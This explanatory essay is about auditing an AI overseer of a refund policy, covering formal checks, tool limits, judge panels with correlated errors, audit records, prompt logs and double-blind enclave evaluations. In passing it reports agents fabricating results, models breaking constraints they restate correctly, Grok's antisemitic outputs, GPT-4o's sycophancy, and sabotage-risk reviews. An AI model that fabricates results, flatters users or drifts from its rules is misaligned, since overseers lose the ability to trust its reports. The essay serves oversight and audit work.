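The example is similar to a refund policy. A user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800, and if the agent books a flight, the hotel stay must not begin before the flight arrives. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on March 16 and a $300 hotel stay that begins on March 15. The $750 total is within budget, but the hotel stay begins a day too early, so the solver rejects the plan. A model that judges the whole plan at once may notice that the price is fine and miss the date.

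Zhou and colleagues tested the method on records from seven agents, using Claude Opus 4.5 in both FormalJudge and the ordinary prompted judge. On the benchmark closest to refund work, which covers food delivery, shopping and travel tasks, the prompted judge's average accuracy was 66%. It rose to 70% when the judge could write and run Python checks, and to 75% with FormalJudge. On a benchmark of agents that fabricate results, FormalJudge's advantage over the prompted judge averaged 28 points.

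These figures measure agreement with the majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers treated as the correct answer. Each model judged every record three times. FormalJudge also used one of these models, and any mistake all three shared became the "correct" answer.

The solver's guarantee also covers only the last step. Zhou and colleagues trace most of the remaining errors to the model breaking down the request incorrectly or misreading the facts. Suppose a verdict depends on four facts and a model reads each correctly 98% of the time. If its errors are independent, all four are right only 0.98⁴ ≈ 92% of the time. If software reads three of them directly from accurate order records, the figure returns to 98%. Much of the benefit for a refund policy would therefore come from using fields the shop already has.

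Software can also limit what an agent can attempt. In *Mozi* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a supervising agent for drug discovery assigns work to agents with different roles. A prompt describes each role, but code also restricts which tools each agent receives. A literature-research agent cannot start a resource-intensive molecular simulation, because it doesn't have the tool. The system also has a permissive debugging mode that gives every agent all the tools, so an operator has to make sure it is off in production.

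The shop could likewise give its refund agent a tool for proposing refunds but none for paying them. The agent then couldn't pay a refund, however it interpreted its prompt, but it could still propose a bad one.

A third design keeps a prompted reviewer but doesn't let it overrule software checks. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrites prompts for tasks such as contract review. One model drafts a change, software checks it, and then another model reviews it. The software counts the edits, looks for instructions to open files or run commands, and confirms that the prompt still produces the required format.

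Over about fifty rounds of rewriting, Wahi logged 13 rejections or reversals. In six of them, the draft passed the code's mechanical checks and the reviewing model approved it, but the measured pass rate then fell, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The system detected these drops only by rerunning the test cases, and it then restored the old prompt.

Wahi also found that rewriting a judge's scoring instructions did little good. With the original instructions, the judge's scores exactly matched the reference scores for 25 of 54 code directories. After each of four successive rewrites, they matched for 23 to 25. Matches rose to 28 when the required format made the judge give its reasons before its score. That is a gain of only three directories, and a model had supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54, so the result needs repeating before anyone treats it as a general rule.

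Ordinary software can be wrong too. In an early version of Wahi's system, a rewrite replaced a judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained readable scores, so the software filled in a 3 out of 5 each time. Because the human scores averaged near 3, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the software selected the broken prompt as the best.

### The refund policy in code

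The shop can divide its own policy in a similar way. Its payment service would take the dates, the price and the final-sale label from the order record, and then follow these steps:

1. If the customer asked more than 30 days after delivery, block the refund.
2. If the item was a final sale, ask the overseer a single question: does the log record that the item arrived damaged? Block the refund if the answer is NO, and send it to a person if the answer is neither YES nor NO.
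3. If the refund is more than $200, hold it until a manager approves it with a separate login.
4. Pay every other refund.

For the cracked lamp, the code finds that twelve days have passed and that the lamp was a final sale. It then prompts the overseer to check for damage, the overseer answers YES, and the shop pays the $60. An overseer that used to overlook the exception for damage can no longer do so, because the code prompts it to check every time. A $5,000 refund now goes to a manager whatever the overseer outputs.

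Some of the policy still can't become code:

| Clause | What code can check | What someone still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| "more than 30 days after delivery" | The number of days between two dates | Whether an early message that only asks how returns work counts as a request |
| "final-sale item" | A label in the order record | Nothing, if the label is right |
| "arrived damaged" | Whether someone filed a damage report | Whether a scuff is damage, and whether it happened before delivery |
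| "the log records" | Whether the log contains an entry | Whether the entry is true |
| "more than $200" | The amount | Whether several smaller refunds on one order belong together |

The shop can settle some of these questions by making the rules more precise. For example, it could add up all the refunds on an order before comparing the total with $200. It could also define damage as anything that affects how the item works or looks from a metre away, but someone would have to judge that from a photograph or a description. Checking whether the log is true is even harder, because the agent wrote it from what the customer said. Neither the code nor an overseer that reads only the log can tell whether the lamp was cracked.

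A spending limit can cap the losses from mistakes that remain. Suppose the payment service pays at most $1,000 a day in automatic refunds on final-sale items and sends the rest to staff. The shop then loses no more than $1,000 a day through that clause, however often the overseer wrongly answers YES. The limit doesn't make the overseer more accurate or help customers whose valid claims the overseer rejects.

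Splitting a policy between prose and code creates a maintenance problem, because the two have to be kept consistent. In Wahi's system, the shared instructions allowed a model to propose up to four edits and three examples at a time, but the code rejected any draft with more than two edits or one example, so a model could follow its instructions and still have its draft rejected. The same would happen at the shop if a manager raised the limit to $250 in the policy text and nobody updated the payment service. The shop can avoid this by storing the figure once and having both the prompt and the code read it from there.

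### Asking a model to show that it has the rules

Some operators add another prompt instead of outside enforcement. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Not an Intern*, Oerther, Oerther and Gadhamshetty propose standing instructions that make a model regularly show that it can still access the rules. At the start of a session, the model has to restate the most important rules in its own words and return a code whose pieces are scattered through the instruction file. Each later check requires a different reply, so that the model can't copy its previous answer. The file also tells the model to write in plain language, because a user will easily notice when it stops doing so.

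Oerther and colleagues tried the opening check on four commercial products. All four returned the code when the instruction file was installed, and none did without it. This shows that the products could retrieve the marked pieces of the file, but the researchers write that a passed check "establishes nothing about subsequent adherence". A failed check is more useful, since it gives the user a reason to restart the session.

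Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, measured the gap between models' ability to restate rules and their adherence to them. Seven models wrote research proposals from briefs that each set five to eight hard constraints. Over several turns, the user then asked for improvements, such as making the proposal more novel or adding a component. After each of the first five turns, the model was asked in a separate request to restate the constraints.

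The models restated the constraints with 97.3% accuracy, but many of their final proposals departed from them. When Claude Opus 4.6 judged the proposals, it found that models had restated the constraints correctly but stretched or broken at least one in between 7.9% of runs (GPT-5.4) and 93.4% (Llama 3.3 70B). When GPT-5.4 judged the same proposals, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%. Most of the departures Opus found were minor, but human raters confirmed the problem, finding a violation in 7.7% of proposals written in a single turn and 36.6% of those written under pressure.

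These models broke constraints even though they had no incentive to, so ordinary requests for improvement can be enough to make a model break its rules. The refund overseer could likewise recite rule 2 perfectly, including the exception for damaged items, and still block the refund for the cracked lamp.

In the study, people also checked 109 proposals and found at least one violation in 30 of them. If the shop had rejected only proposals that the model judges scored as a clear breach (2 or less on a scale from 0 to 4), it would have caught 5 of those 30. Kruthof concludes that the published scores understate how often models break the constraints.

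### Adding more overseers

Another common safeguard is to ask several models and take a vote. If their errors were independent, a large panel would almost never be wrong. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven developers. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 items, the correct answer was the majority choice of 100 people.

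Kohli estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth with a standard formula:

*effective votes = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)φ]*

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. Nine judges count as nine votes if φ is 0 and as one vote if φ is 1. The measured φ was 0.391, so the panel counted as 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

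All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, where fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was right only 90.9% of the time. The panel's overall accuracy was 72.0%, almost the same as the best single judge's 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

An operator can't replace a panel with its best member without an answer key to identify that member. On the main task, the panel was still about 4.5 points more accurate than the average judge. Kohli also deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable answers that a narrow human majority rejected. But that can't fully explain the shared errors, because the panel was worth only about two votes on a separate test of choosing the better response.

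*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat higher figure, with a panel of ten open-weight judges worth 3.51 independent votes. Using different models helps a little. Errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39 between two Qwen judges that differed only in their random training seed, compared with 0.24 on average between different models.

For the shop, the correlation determines how much a second overseer is worth. Suppose each of two overseers misses 5% of violations, and the shop pays only if both answer ALLOW. With independent errors, both would miss the same violation 0.25% of the time. If their misses are as correlated as the errors in Kohli's panel, the probability is

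0.05² + 0.391 × 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 2.1%.

The second overseer still removes more than half of the misses, which may be worth the price of another request. But a shop that assumed the two overseers' errors were independent would expect only about one-eighth of the misses it actually got. Adding the second overseer would also hold up more valid refunds. If each overseer wrongly stops 3% of them, with the same correlation, together they stop about 4.8%.

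The text under review can sway an overseer, and a panel gives little protection if the same text sways its other members. For clauses that code can check, the shop would do better to have the payment service compare dates or amounts. Such a check doesn't interpret text the way the models do, although it will repeat any mistake in the order record.

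## What a record must contain for an audit

Suppose a shop refuses a refund on a cracked final-sale lamp in October, and an auditor takes up the customer's complaint the following June. By then the shop has edited its policy twice and replaced its overseer. The auditor has to find out what the rules were in October, what system applied them, and how well that system worked. Each question needs its own records, because a shop might have kept every version of its policy without recording which model snapshot applied it, or recorded the snapshot without ever measuring its errors.

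### What the rules were

The auditor needs the policy text exactly as the overseer received it. A summary such as "damaged final-sale items qualify for a refund" leaves out the condition that the log must record the damage, and that condition may have decided the case. Operators often build prompts from templates, with slots that software fills in for each request. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues ask researchers to publish such templates with filled-in examples and to mark which parts are fixed (*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, 2025). For an audit, the shop should also save each complete request as its software sent it.

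A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and changing a single character of the file gives a different code. If the shop deposited the hash of its policy with an outside party in September, the auditor can recalculate it from the saved policy in June. A match shows that nobody has altered the policy since September, but not that the overseer received it. The shop could also deposit hashes of a generous policy and a strict one, and later produce whichever suited it. To prevent this, the shop can number its deposits so that the auditor can ask for all of them, and its software can store the policy's hash with every verdict.

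An audit needs the history of changes to a prompt as much as its text. Neumann and colleagues want prompt documentation to include each version, the reasons for each change, the deployment settings and the people involved in approval. Reasons are hard to recover later. In April 2026 Willison quoted an instruction from OpenAI's coding agent Codex that told GPT-5.5 never to talk about goblins, raccoons or pigeons unless they were clearly relevant. A reader can't tell from the instruction what had gone wrong or whether it is safe to delete. The line "Damage after delivery does not count" in the refund policy would be almost as puzzling if the shop had not recorded that it was added because a new overseer was allowing refunds on lamps that customers had broken.

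### What change logs reveal and miss

After an unauthorised edit like the one to Grok's prompt in May 2025, a dated log lets staff compare the time of each edit with the time of the first bad answers. But this kind of edit is also the most likely to be missing from a log kept by hand. The software that sends the prompt should write the log, so that the log includes every change, approved or not.

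Publishing the prompts afterwards did not solve this problem for xAI. In July 2025 Grok began posting antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler". From the prompts xAI had published, Willison guessed that the cause was an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. In an explanation that Willison added two days later, xAI blamed a different set of instructions, including one about not being afraid to offend people. Those instructions had never appeared in the published history, so even a careful outsider with the whole public log could not have found them there. Willison attributed the gap to xAI publishing its prompts manually and recommended updating the public copy automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

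The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, doubted that a prompt could explain the episode at all, because a small edit would not push other models that far. If he is right, even a complete prompt log records only part of the cause. The rest is how the model reacts to the wording, which an auditor can learn only by testing that model.

OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o shows the same limit more clearly. The update made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI rolled it back and changed the system prompt, and Neumann and colleagues note that the model needed further adjustments after that. A log of prompts alone would include the change to the system prompt but not the model update that caused the problem. The shop's log should therefore record changes to the model, the host and the surrounding code alongside edits to the policy. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in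 the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, uses the incident to argue for a written description of how a model is meant to behave. OpenAI had already written that its models should not be sycophantic, which gave it a standard for judging the new behaviour as a fault.

### Anthropic's prompt archive

Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude chat apps on one long page, an archive that Willison traces back to July 2024. Willison had Claude Code split the page into a separate file for each model and load the versions, with matching dates, into Git, a program that tracks changes to files. Anyone can now see which lines changed between two versions, and Willison used this to write up the differences between the prompts for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

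Such an archive can also show when the prompt for a model already in use was edited. In November 2025 Anthropic added a passage to the prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 that lets Claude insist on respectful treatment from abusive users. A researcher who found Sonnet 4.5 behaving differently in December than in October could see from the archive that the prompt had changed in between, and so would not have to assume that the model's weights had changed.

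The archive covers only the chat apps, so Willison had to intercept Claude Code's system prompt on its way to the model to read it. The archive also doesn't help with the shop's overseer, which would reach Claude through the programming interface and use the shop's own policy text. Like any collection of prompts, the archive doesn't include error rates.

### What system ran the rules

The deployment configuration is easier to record at the time than to reconstruct later. Baltes and colleagues, a group of 22 researchers, have published detailed guidelines on what to record when studying language models, first issued in August 2025 and last revised in June 2026. They cite a review of 72 security and software-engineering papers in which every paper had at least one pitfall specific to language models, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls found. The guidelines separate requirements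 ("must") from recommendations ("should").

| What researchers report | Strength |
|---|---|
| The exact model or tool version, the settings they chose, and the date of the run | Must |
| All prompts, or summaries and examples where confidentiality prevents full publication | Must |
| For a model that acts as a judge, the criteria, scales and examples in its prompt | Must |
| Default settings, file checksums, and the level and method of any compression | Should |
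| Full logs of requests and replies, and of the tools that the model used | Should, in most kinds of study |

Default settings are on the list because a host can change them, so "we used the defaults" may mean something else a year later.

How precisely an operator can identify the system depends on who runs it. OpenAI's answers come with a "system fingerprint", a code for the server configuration. If the fingerprints from October and June differ, the auditor knows that something has changed, but cannot find out what or restore the earlier setup. If the shop runs an open model itself, a checksum (a hash of the model file) identifies the exact weights, and an auditor can use it to confirm that a copy is the same.

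Even a complete copy of the request may not contain everything the model received. In August 2025 Willison sent GPT-5 the words "current date" through OpenAI's programming interface and got the right date back, though nothing in the request contained it. When he used a system prompt to ask for French, the date came back in French. OpenAI was evidently adding its own text. Such text could change the result of an exact rerun of the lamp case. If the log gave the delivery date but not the date of the customer's request, the overseer might count the days up to today's date. The count would be twelve days in October but about eight months in a rerun the following June, so rule 1 would block a refund it had not blocked before. The shop can avoid this by writing both dates into the log.

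If the overseer can open the order record, there is another gap in the audit trail, because the record may change after the verdict. Baltes and colleagues recommend logging each tool call with its inputs, result and place in the sequence. The auditor can then see what the overseer saw in October, even if staff have since corrected the order.

For most kinds of study, the guidelines recommend saving the replies but don't require it. They were written for research papers, where a missing detail usually leads to a request for a small revision. An operator should treat saving the replies as a requirement, because the replies outlast the model. Under the guidelines, researchers may study a product whose workings are secret, but they must fully disclose their own measuring instruments. An overseer that produces a company's safety figures is such an instrument, which is a reason to hold its operator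 to the stricter standard.

### How well the system worked

Weng and colleagues designed their Judge Card for this question. They want benchmark creators to publish one for their judge model, along with the model's accuracy.

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Judge | Model, provider, snapshot or version, and date of the audit |
| Policy and data | Which policy, its strict and lenient variants, and which test cases |
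| Decoding | Temperature, how the request enforces the answer format, and how the code reads answers and retries |
| Baseline | Number of identical reruns, and the repeat noise |
| Rewording | Excess flip rate for each kind of rewrite, with margins of error |
| Real policy changes | How many verdicts changed from strict to lenient, and in which direction |
| Clear cases | Share of changed verdicts that they class as unreasonable |
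| Parse failures | Number of unreadable answers, with a best-case and a worst-case result |
| Summary | Policy Invariance Score, with its weights and scale |

The field for parse failures may look like a technicality, but it lets a reader recalculate the result. Gemini 3 Flash had 735 pairs of verdicts to compare, and 153 of them included an answer that the code could not read. On the 582 readable pairs, its excess flip rate was 7.6%. Anyone who prefers to count the unreadable pairs as changed verdicts can add them in, after subtracting the repeat noise of 1.1%:

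(582 × 7.6% + 153 × 98.9%) ÷ 735 ≈ 26.6%

A card that gave only the 7.6% would omit the more alarming figure, and a reader could not work it out. The retry rule matters for the same reason. Weng and colleagues allowed two retries after an unreadable answer, so an operator whose code allows none would see more failures than the card indicates.

The record also needs the judge's name, because verdicts depend on the judge. When Weng and colleagues gave four judges the same cases and the same policy, pairs of judges agreed on 63% to 88% of verdicts. Of the cases where rewording changed the verdict of at least one judge in a pair, fewer than a fifth changed for both. An auditor therefore can't use one judge's card to predict which of another judge's verdicts would change with rewording.

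The card is an incomplete record for an audit. It identifies the policy but doesn't include its text, and it has no fields for the host, the numerical precision, the raw replies or the history of changes. It also omits the rate of missed violations, which matters most to the shop. Weng and colleagues fill some of these gaps elsewhere by publishing their rewrites, every annotator's ratings and a script that checks whether each rewrite passed, so that a sceptic can dispute individual judgments.

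Neumann and colleagues would add tests in different settings and languages, deliberate attacks, and a count of refusals of safe requests. They would repeat all of these after each change to the prompt or its surroundings. The shop's test cases so far are all honest and in English, so the record does not cover how the overseer would handle a Spanish complaint or a forged inspection note.

### A specimen record

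The record below is invented, including the names, the hash and all the results. It covers the refund overseer after the shop changed models and added the sentence about damage after delivery.

| Part of the record | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| **What the rules were** | |
| Policy text | Version 3, full text attached, hash beginning 7c1e 90ab |
| In force | From September 14, 2026, 09:00 UTC |
| Change from version 2 | Added to rule 2: "Damage after delivery does not count" |
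| Reason and approval | The new overseer allowed six refunds on lamps that customers had broken. Proposed by the returns manager, approved by the head of customer service |
| **What system ran them** | |
| Overseer | Example-2, snapshot of August 20, 2026, developed by Example Labs |
| Host and precision | Example Cloud. The host does not disclose the precision |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0, at most 400 tokens, no fixed seed available |
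| Message format | Policy as system message, agent's log as user message |
| Tools | None |
| Answer-reading code | Version 12. Accepts only ALLOW, BLOCK or ESCALATE, retries once, then escalates |
| Outside enforcement | The payment provider requires a manager's login above $200 |
| **How well it worked** | |
| Test cases | 300 new violations (120 late, 90 final-sale, 90 above $200) and 300 new valid refunds, each decided by two employees who had not seen the verdicts |
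| Misses | 0 of 300, so below 1.0% with 95% confidence. On final-sale items 0 of 90, so below 3.3% |
| False alarms | 14 of 300 |
| Repeat noise | All 600 cases sent twice, 9 verdicts differed, none of them an ALLOW on a violation |
| Rewrite tested | Exception moved to the front of the policy. On 200 final-sale cases, 7 verdicts differed, against 3 between identical runs |
| Unreadable replies | 5 of 1,400. A retry fixed 4, and the other counts as a false alarm |
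| Raw material | All 1,405 replies, with requests, times and any notices from the host |
| Known gaps | No forged documents, no complaints in other languages, hidden text from the host unknown |

An auditor who has the counts can disagree with the shop's interpretation of them. For example, the rewrite has an excess flip rate of 2 points, but chance could easily produce a difference of 7 changed verdicts against 3. The shop should therefore not conclude that moving the exception is harmful, or that it is safe.

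With this record and the saved requests, the auditor can return to the October complaint. Perhaps the customer wrote that the lamp "came out of the box cracked", but the agent logged only "lamp base cracked". The overseer therefore had no evidence that the damage came before delivery, and it answered BLOCK under version 3 of the policy. The verdict was right given the log, but the log left out what the customer had said about when the damage happened. The error rates in the specimen would not have revealed this omission, since the shop measured the overseer on logs and did not check the logs against conversations. The auditor could find it only because the shop had also kept the original message.

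Saving conversations creates a privacy problem. Baltes and colleagues tell researchers to remove personal details before publication and to mark what they changed. But removing a customer's name from a log changes the request, and a model may respond differently to the edited version. The shop should keep the originals under restricted access for as long as the law allows, and give edited copies only to readers who don't need to rerun them.

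A record also needs rules about when it expires:

| Event | What the shop tests again |
|---|---|
| Any edit to the policy, even one meant only to clarify | Cases that depend on the edited rule, and a sample of the others |
| A new snapshot, host or precision | All 600 cases |
| New answer-reading code | The saved replies, run through the new code without calling the model |
| A different mix of refunds, such as after a clearance sale | New cases of the kind that has become common |
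| A trick that fools the overseer | New cases that use the trick |
| An announced retirement date | One last full run, including new hostile cases, while the model is still available |
| Six months with none of these events | All 600 cases, in case the host has changed something silently |

The test of new answer-reading code costs almost nothing, which is another reason to keep the replies.

### What current rules require

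Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risk, a category that includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to Chan, Measure 7.1 of the code requires the report to describe the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting principles and instructions, which topics it should refuse, and its system prompt. The code also matters to companies that haven't signed, since it will serve as a benchmark for complying with the AI Act.

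The requirement refers to "the system prompt" as if each model had only one. Grok 4 had separate prompts for its chat product and for outside software, and only the chat prompt included an instruction to take a non-partisan view on certain political questions. Chan argues that a company must submit the prompts for all of its own products that use the model, because otherwise the AI Office can't judge whether the safeguards fit the risks. Chan also suggests comparing the submitted prompts with those that outsiders have extracted from the products. This comparison might have exposed a gap like the one in Grok's published history. This is one researcher's interpretation of the code, and it doesn't cover prompts that other businesses write. The shop's refund policy would therefore not appear in the report, even if the shop's overseer ran on a model that the code covers.

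The US executive order of July 2025 lets vendors offer a system prompt as evidence of neutrality, but the prompt is only the first part of an audit record. It doesn't identify the model snapshot or the host, or show how often the model follows the rules. A purchasing agency that relied on it would be certifying only what the vendor intended the model to do.

Illinois has gone further toward outside checking. MINT Research's *AVERI tested Gemini on prompts Google was never allowed to see* describes a state law, signed in July 2026, that will require frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission yearly independent audits of their compliance from January 1, 2028, and to publish summaries. The auditors may see a great deal, but a published summary won't let anyone else recalculate an error rate.

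### Evidence that the public cannot see

Full publication has its own risks. A customer who reads rule 2 learns that a final-sale item can be refunded if the log contains a note about damage. Publishing the test cases would be worse, since the shop or its supplier could then adjust the overseer until it passed those 600 cases without improving on any others.

The shop can publish a shortened record and give the full one to the auditor. If the public version includes a hash of the full version, the shop can't change the full version later without detection. But if the hidden part is short, someone could use the hash to work it out. For example, a customer who knew every rule except the dollar limit could hash the file with each possible amount until the result matched. The shop can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it and giving the string only to the auditor.

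A review's published conclusions can depend on evidence that the public cannot see. In March 2026, METR, a group that assesses risks from advanced AI, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR had access to five passages missing from the public report and to answers to its questions (METR, 2026).

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than a reader of that version would have concluded. Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions. METR changed some wording after feedback but none of its conclusions.

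METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Outsiders still can't check the conclusions, but they know where evidence is missing. The shop could do the same with little effort by listing what it has removed from its public record and which results depend on it.

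### A double-blind test

Keeping test questions secret is a separate problem. An auditor testing a commercial model usually has to send the questions to the company that runs it. The company might train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the next score would mean little. The auditor could avoid this by running the model on other machines, but that requires the model's weights, which developers guard closely. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no outside evaluator who has received a frontier model's weights to keep a benchmark secret.

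In August 2026 they reported a pilot in which neither side had to hand over its secret. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts from MLCommons, a benchmarking organisation, that no model had ever processed. They covered dangers such as cyberattacks, self-harm and weapons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private prompts. The method relies on an enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. In outline, it works like this:

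1. One party starts an enclave on a rented computer. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
2. The chip calculates a hash of each layer of software as it loads, and signs the hashes with a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer built in. Both parties compare them with the values they expect.
3. The developer uploads the model, and the auditor uploads the test questions, each with the code needed to run them.
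4. Each party reviews the other's code. Either may black out sections that contain trade secrets, but a program confirms that the hidden sections use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
5. When both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whoever they agreed should receive it.

According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators in a 2026 pilot could not see Gemini's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses. OpenMined, the nonprofit that develops PySyft, had tried the idea in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute, but only with public material. The 2026 pilot was the first in which both sides had confidential material to protect.

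The guarantee was weaker than the design allows. Gemini depends on proprietary code that the team did not have time to replace with open software, so AVERI could not inspect all of it and the program could not confirm that all of it used approved functions. AVERI knew and accepted this. The operating system inside the enclave came from Google. Outsiders can read its source code but can't rebuild an identical copy, because each build includes private signing keys. Without a rebuild, a matching hash shows that the software is the expected version but doesn't independently prove what that version contains. Google's services also signed and verified the report of the hashes.

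These gaps matter more because Google was both the cloud company and the developer from whom AVERI was hiding its questions. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip manufacturer don't work together against them. Nothing suggests that Google looked at the questions, but AVERI had to trust Google on some points where the method is meant to make trust unnecessary. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google's announcement, states that Google cannot see the prompts and leaves the qualifications to the technical report.

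The public learned even less about the model than about the method. MINT Research reports that AVERI graded the answers and gave Google a confidential report, and that nobody published a safety score. The pilot shows that two organisations can run such a test, but it gives outsiders no result to check.

A double-blind test of the refund overseer would let an auditor try forged inspection notes that neither the shop nor the model's developer had seen. The enclave would need a copy of the model as well as the shop's policy and code, so the developer would have to cooperate. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at under 5%, citing measurements by the chipmaker Nvidia, and found that legal agreements and code review took far more effort. A lamp shop would struggle to arrange this alone, but a developer might offer it to many customers.

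A successful test would still apply only to the system inside the enclave. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026), in *Don't Trust the Process*, argue that technical methods of verifying AI rest on simplifying assumptions, and that dishonest companies can exploit the resulting loopholes while the public trusts the process. The procedure that Trask and colleagues describe has such a loophole, because no step compares the uploaded model with the one that answers customers. A shop could submit a careful overseer for the test and use a cheaper one for real refunds. To detect this, the auditor could run a random sample of saved requests from the shop's live system in the enclave, and check whether the verdicts differ from the live ones by more than the normal variation between repeated runs.
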